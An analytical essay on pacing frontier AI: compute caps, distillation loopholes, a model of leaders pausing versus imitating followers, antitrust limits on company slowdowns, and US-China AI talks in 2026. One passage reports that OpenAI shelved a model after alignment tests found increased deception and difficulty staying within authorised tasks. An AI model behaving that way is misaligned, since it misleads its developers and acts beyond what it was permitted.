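At the fourfold rate, the cap would fall to the level of DeepSeek's V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, in two and a half years. After five years, inspectors would have to look for training runs costing about $200,000 at V3's price per operation, and less on newer chips. Governments could slow this decline by also restricting research into better methods, but researchers can exchange ideas without moving anything an inspector could count.

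Distillation is another loophole. Training V4 Pro on 80 billion tokens of another model's answers would take about 2.4 × 10²² operations, less than a four-thousandth of the original cap. Even if the cap fell fourfold each year, this training would still be legal after five years. An agreement would therefore have to cover access to strong models as well as the computing used to train new ones.

A compute limit is therefore better for delaying a capability by a few years than for blocking it permanently. Toner thinks controls built into chips could be a promising way to verify a US-China agreement, though they need much more technical work.

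### Pausing for longer than the lag

Suppose the leaders are four months ahead of every follower and agree to stop improving their models for six months. Followers that do all their own research continue at their usual speed, so they catch up after four months and are two months ahead at the end. Followers that only imitate slow down as they run out of things to copy, and never overtake the leaders.

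Most followers are probably somewhere in between. One simple way to represent them is

follower's progress per month = *q* + (1 − *q*) × gap / 4

where *q* is the share of its ordinary progress that the follower makes by itself. The gap is how far behind it is, measured in months of the leaders' normal progress, and counts as zero once the follower has passed them. With a gap of four months, the follower advances by one month per month whatever *q* is. Before the pause, then, all these followers have exactly the same lag.

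| Share of progress the follower makes by itself (*q*) | Position after a six-month pause |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 months ahead of the leaders |
| 75% | 1 month ahead |
| 50% | About a week ahead |
| 25% | Just under two weeks behind |
| 0% | Almost 1 month behind |

If the leaders paused, they would lose most of their lead even to a follower that depends on them completely, because the follower would have time to copy what they had already released. But they would still be first when they resumed.

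Those who pause might not find out until late in the pause whether a follower depends on imitation. After three months, a fully independent follower would be one month behind and a fully dependent one would be 1.9 months behind. Published estimates of Kimi K3's lag ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 months, so the usual measurements couldn't reliably detect a 0.9-month difference.

Amodei proposes slowing down, which is less drastic than stopping. If the leaders permanently halved their speed, an independent follower would still overtake them after eight months. A fully dependent follower would eventually slow to half speed too and remain four calendar months behind.

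Losing access to American models would probably set the leading Chinese developers back only a few months, which puts them in the upper half of the table. Chip shortages would limit how far they could go on their own. Even so, if the leading American developers pause for longer than their lead, a follower will probably pass them unless the follower's government also agrees to the pause.

Preventing distillation would also put two goals of American companies in conflict. It would lengthen their lead, which gives them more time for a pause, but followers that had learned to manage without American models would no longer slow down when the Americans did.

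### Agreement between companies

OpenAI has already shelved one model on its own, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It did so because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

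OpenAI remained among the leaders after withholding a model for safety reasons, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. But withholding one model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on its successors. Google also took first place in the meantime, so OpenAI's caution did not slow frontier progress overall.

A joint delay would do more, but it could violate competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. To customers, a slowdown for safety can look like any other cartel. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one.

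Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed document, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown at all.

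Some critics oppose an antitrust exemption for the companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger of commercial incentives but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which makes a deal look more achievable. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserves the companies' current ranking benefits the leader, even if its proposer is sincere.

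The antitrust objection to a safety agreement becomes more serious if the window closes. With fewer companies involved, an agreement would be easier to reach, but the companies could also more easily use it to raise prices or exclude newcomers. A narrow antitrust waiver could reduce this danger by letting companies discuss test results and release dates with a regulator present, but not prices or customers.

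Legislation avoids some of these problems because it binds companies that wouldn't join voluntarily and doesn't require competitors to make a private deal. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that when a sizeable number of developers can build powerful AI, a great deal depends on how carefully each one trains, tests and safeguards its models. American legislation would cover most of the current leaders, but it would not directly bind developers in China. Covering them would require an agreement between governments.

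### Agreement between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), the talks were a significant outcome of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in May.

In July, ministers from the Asia-Pacific economies met in Chengdu and issued a statement encouraging voluntary cooperation on standards, according to SESEC's *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Such cooperation is useful, but neither the statement nor the two governments' discussion of distillation in Chengdu that month limited what anyone could build.

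The September agenda was more ambitious. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, expected the US and China to discuss frontier models, intellectual property theft and the risks of open-source models. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the discussions left out export controls on chips.

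Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such incidents at their Washington summit a few days later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and that their officials were due to continue the dialogue by November.

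A channel for reporting incidents is useful however far the follower is behind the leader. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel also avoids some of the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where knowing a rival's capability leads teams to cut corners, because a government can report that a system malfunctioned without revealing how good its best models are.

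Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi appealing more broadly for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

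The military commitment covers how governments use AI, so it doesn't slow either side's research. Each can accept it without knowing who is ahead. A limit on training or capability would be harder to agree on, partly because the two sides would have to define what they were limiting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but did not discuss a specific definition.

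The chip dispute also makes it harder to agree on a limit. The new American rule on renting chips abroad was three days old when the leaders met, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that major disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained. China has little reason to accept a limit that would lock in an American lead, and the United States has little reason to give up the controls if it thinks they maintain that lead. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

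The two governments' interests are closer on criminals and terrorists. Neither government wants a terrorist to have a model that can design a virus, whichever country the model came from. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that has been running since 2019 explore whether the two countries could coordinate against the misuse of AI by such groups.

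The United States and China could begin by agreeing on tests that a model must pass before anyone publishes its weights. This would lengthen the adaptation buffer without requiring either country to stop its research. It would hurt Chinese developers more, because they publish most of the best open-weight models and use them to win customers abroad. China might want something in return, most obviously access to chips, although the American government has so far kept export controls out of the talks.
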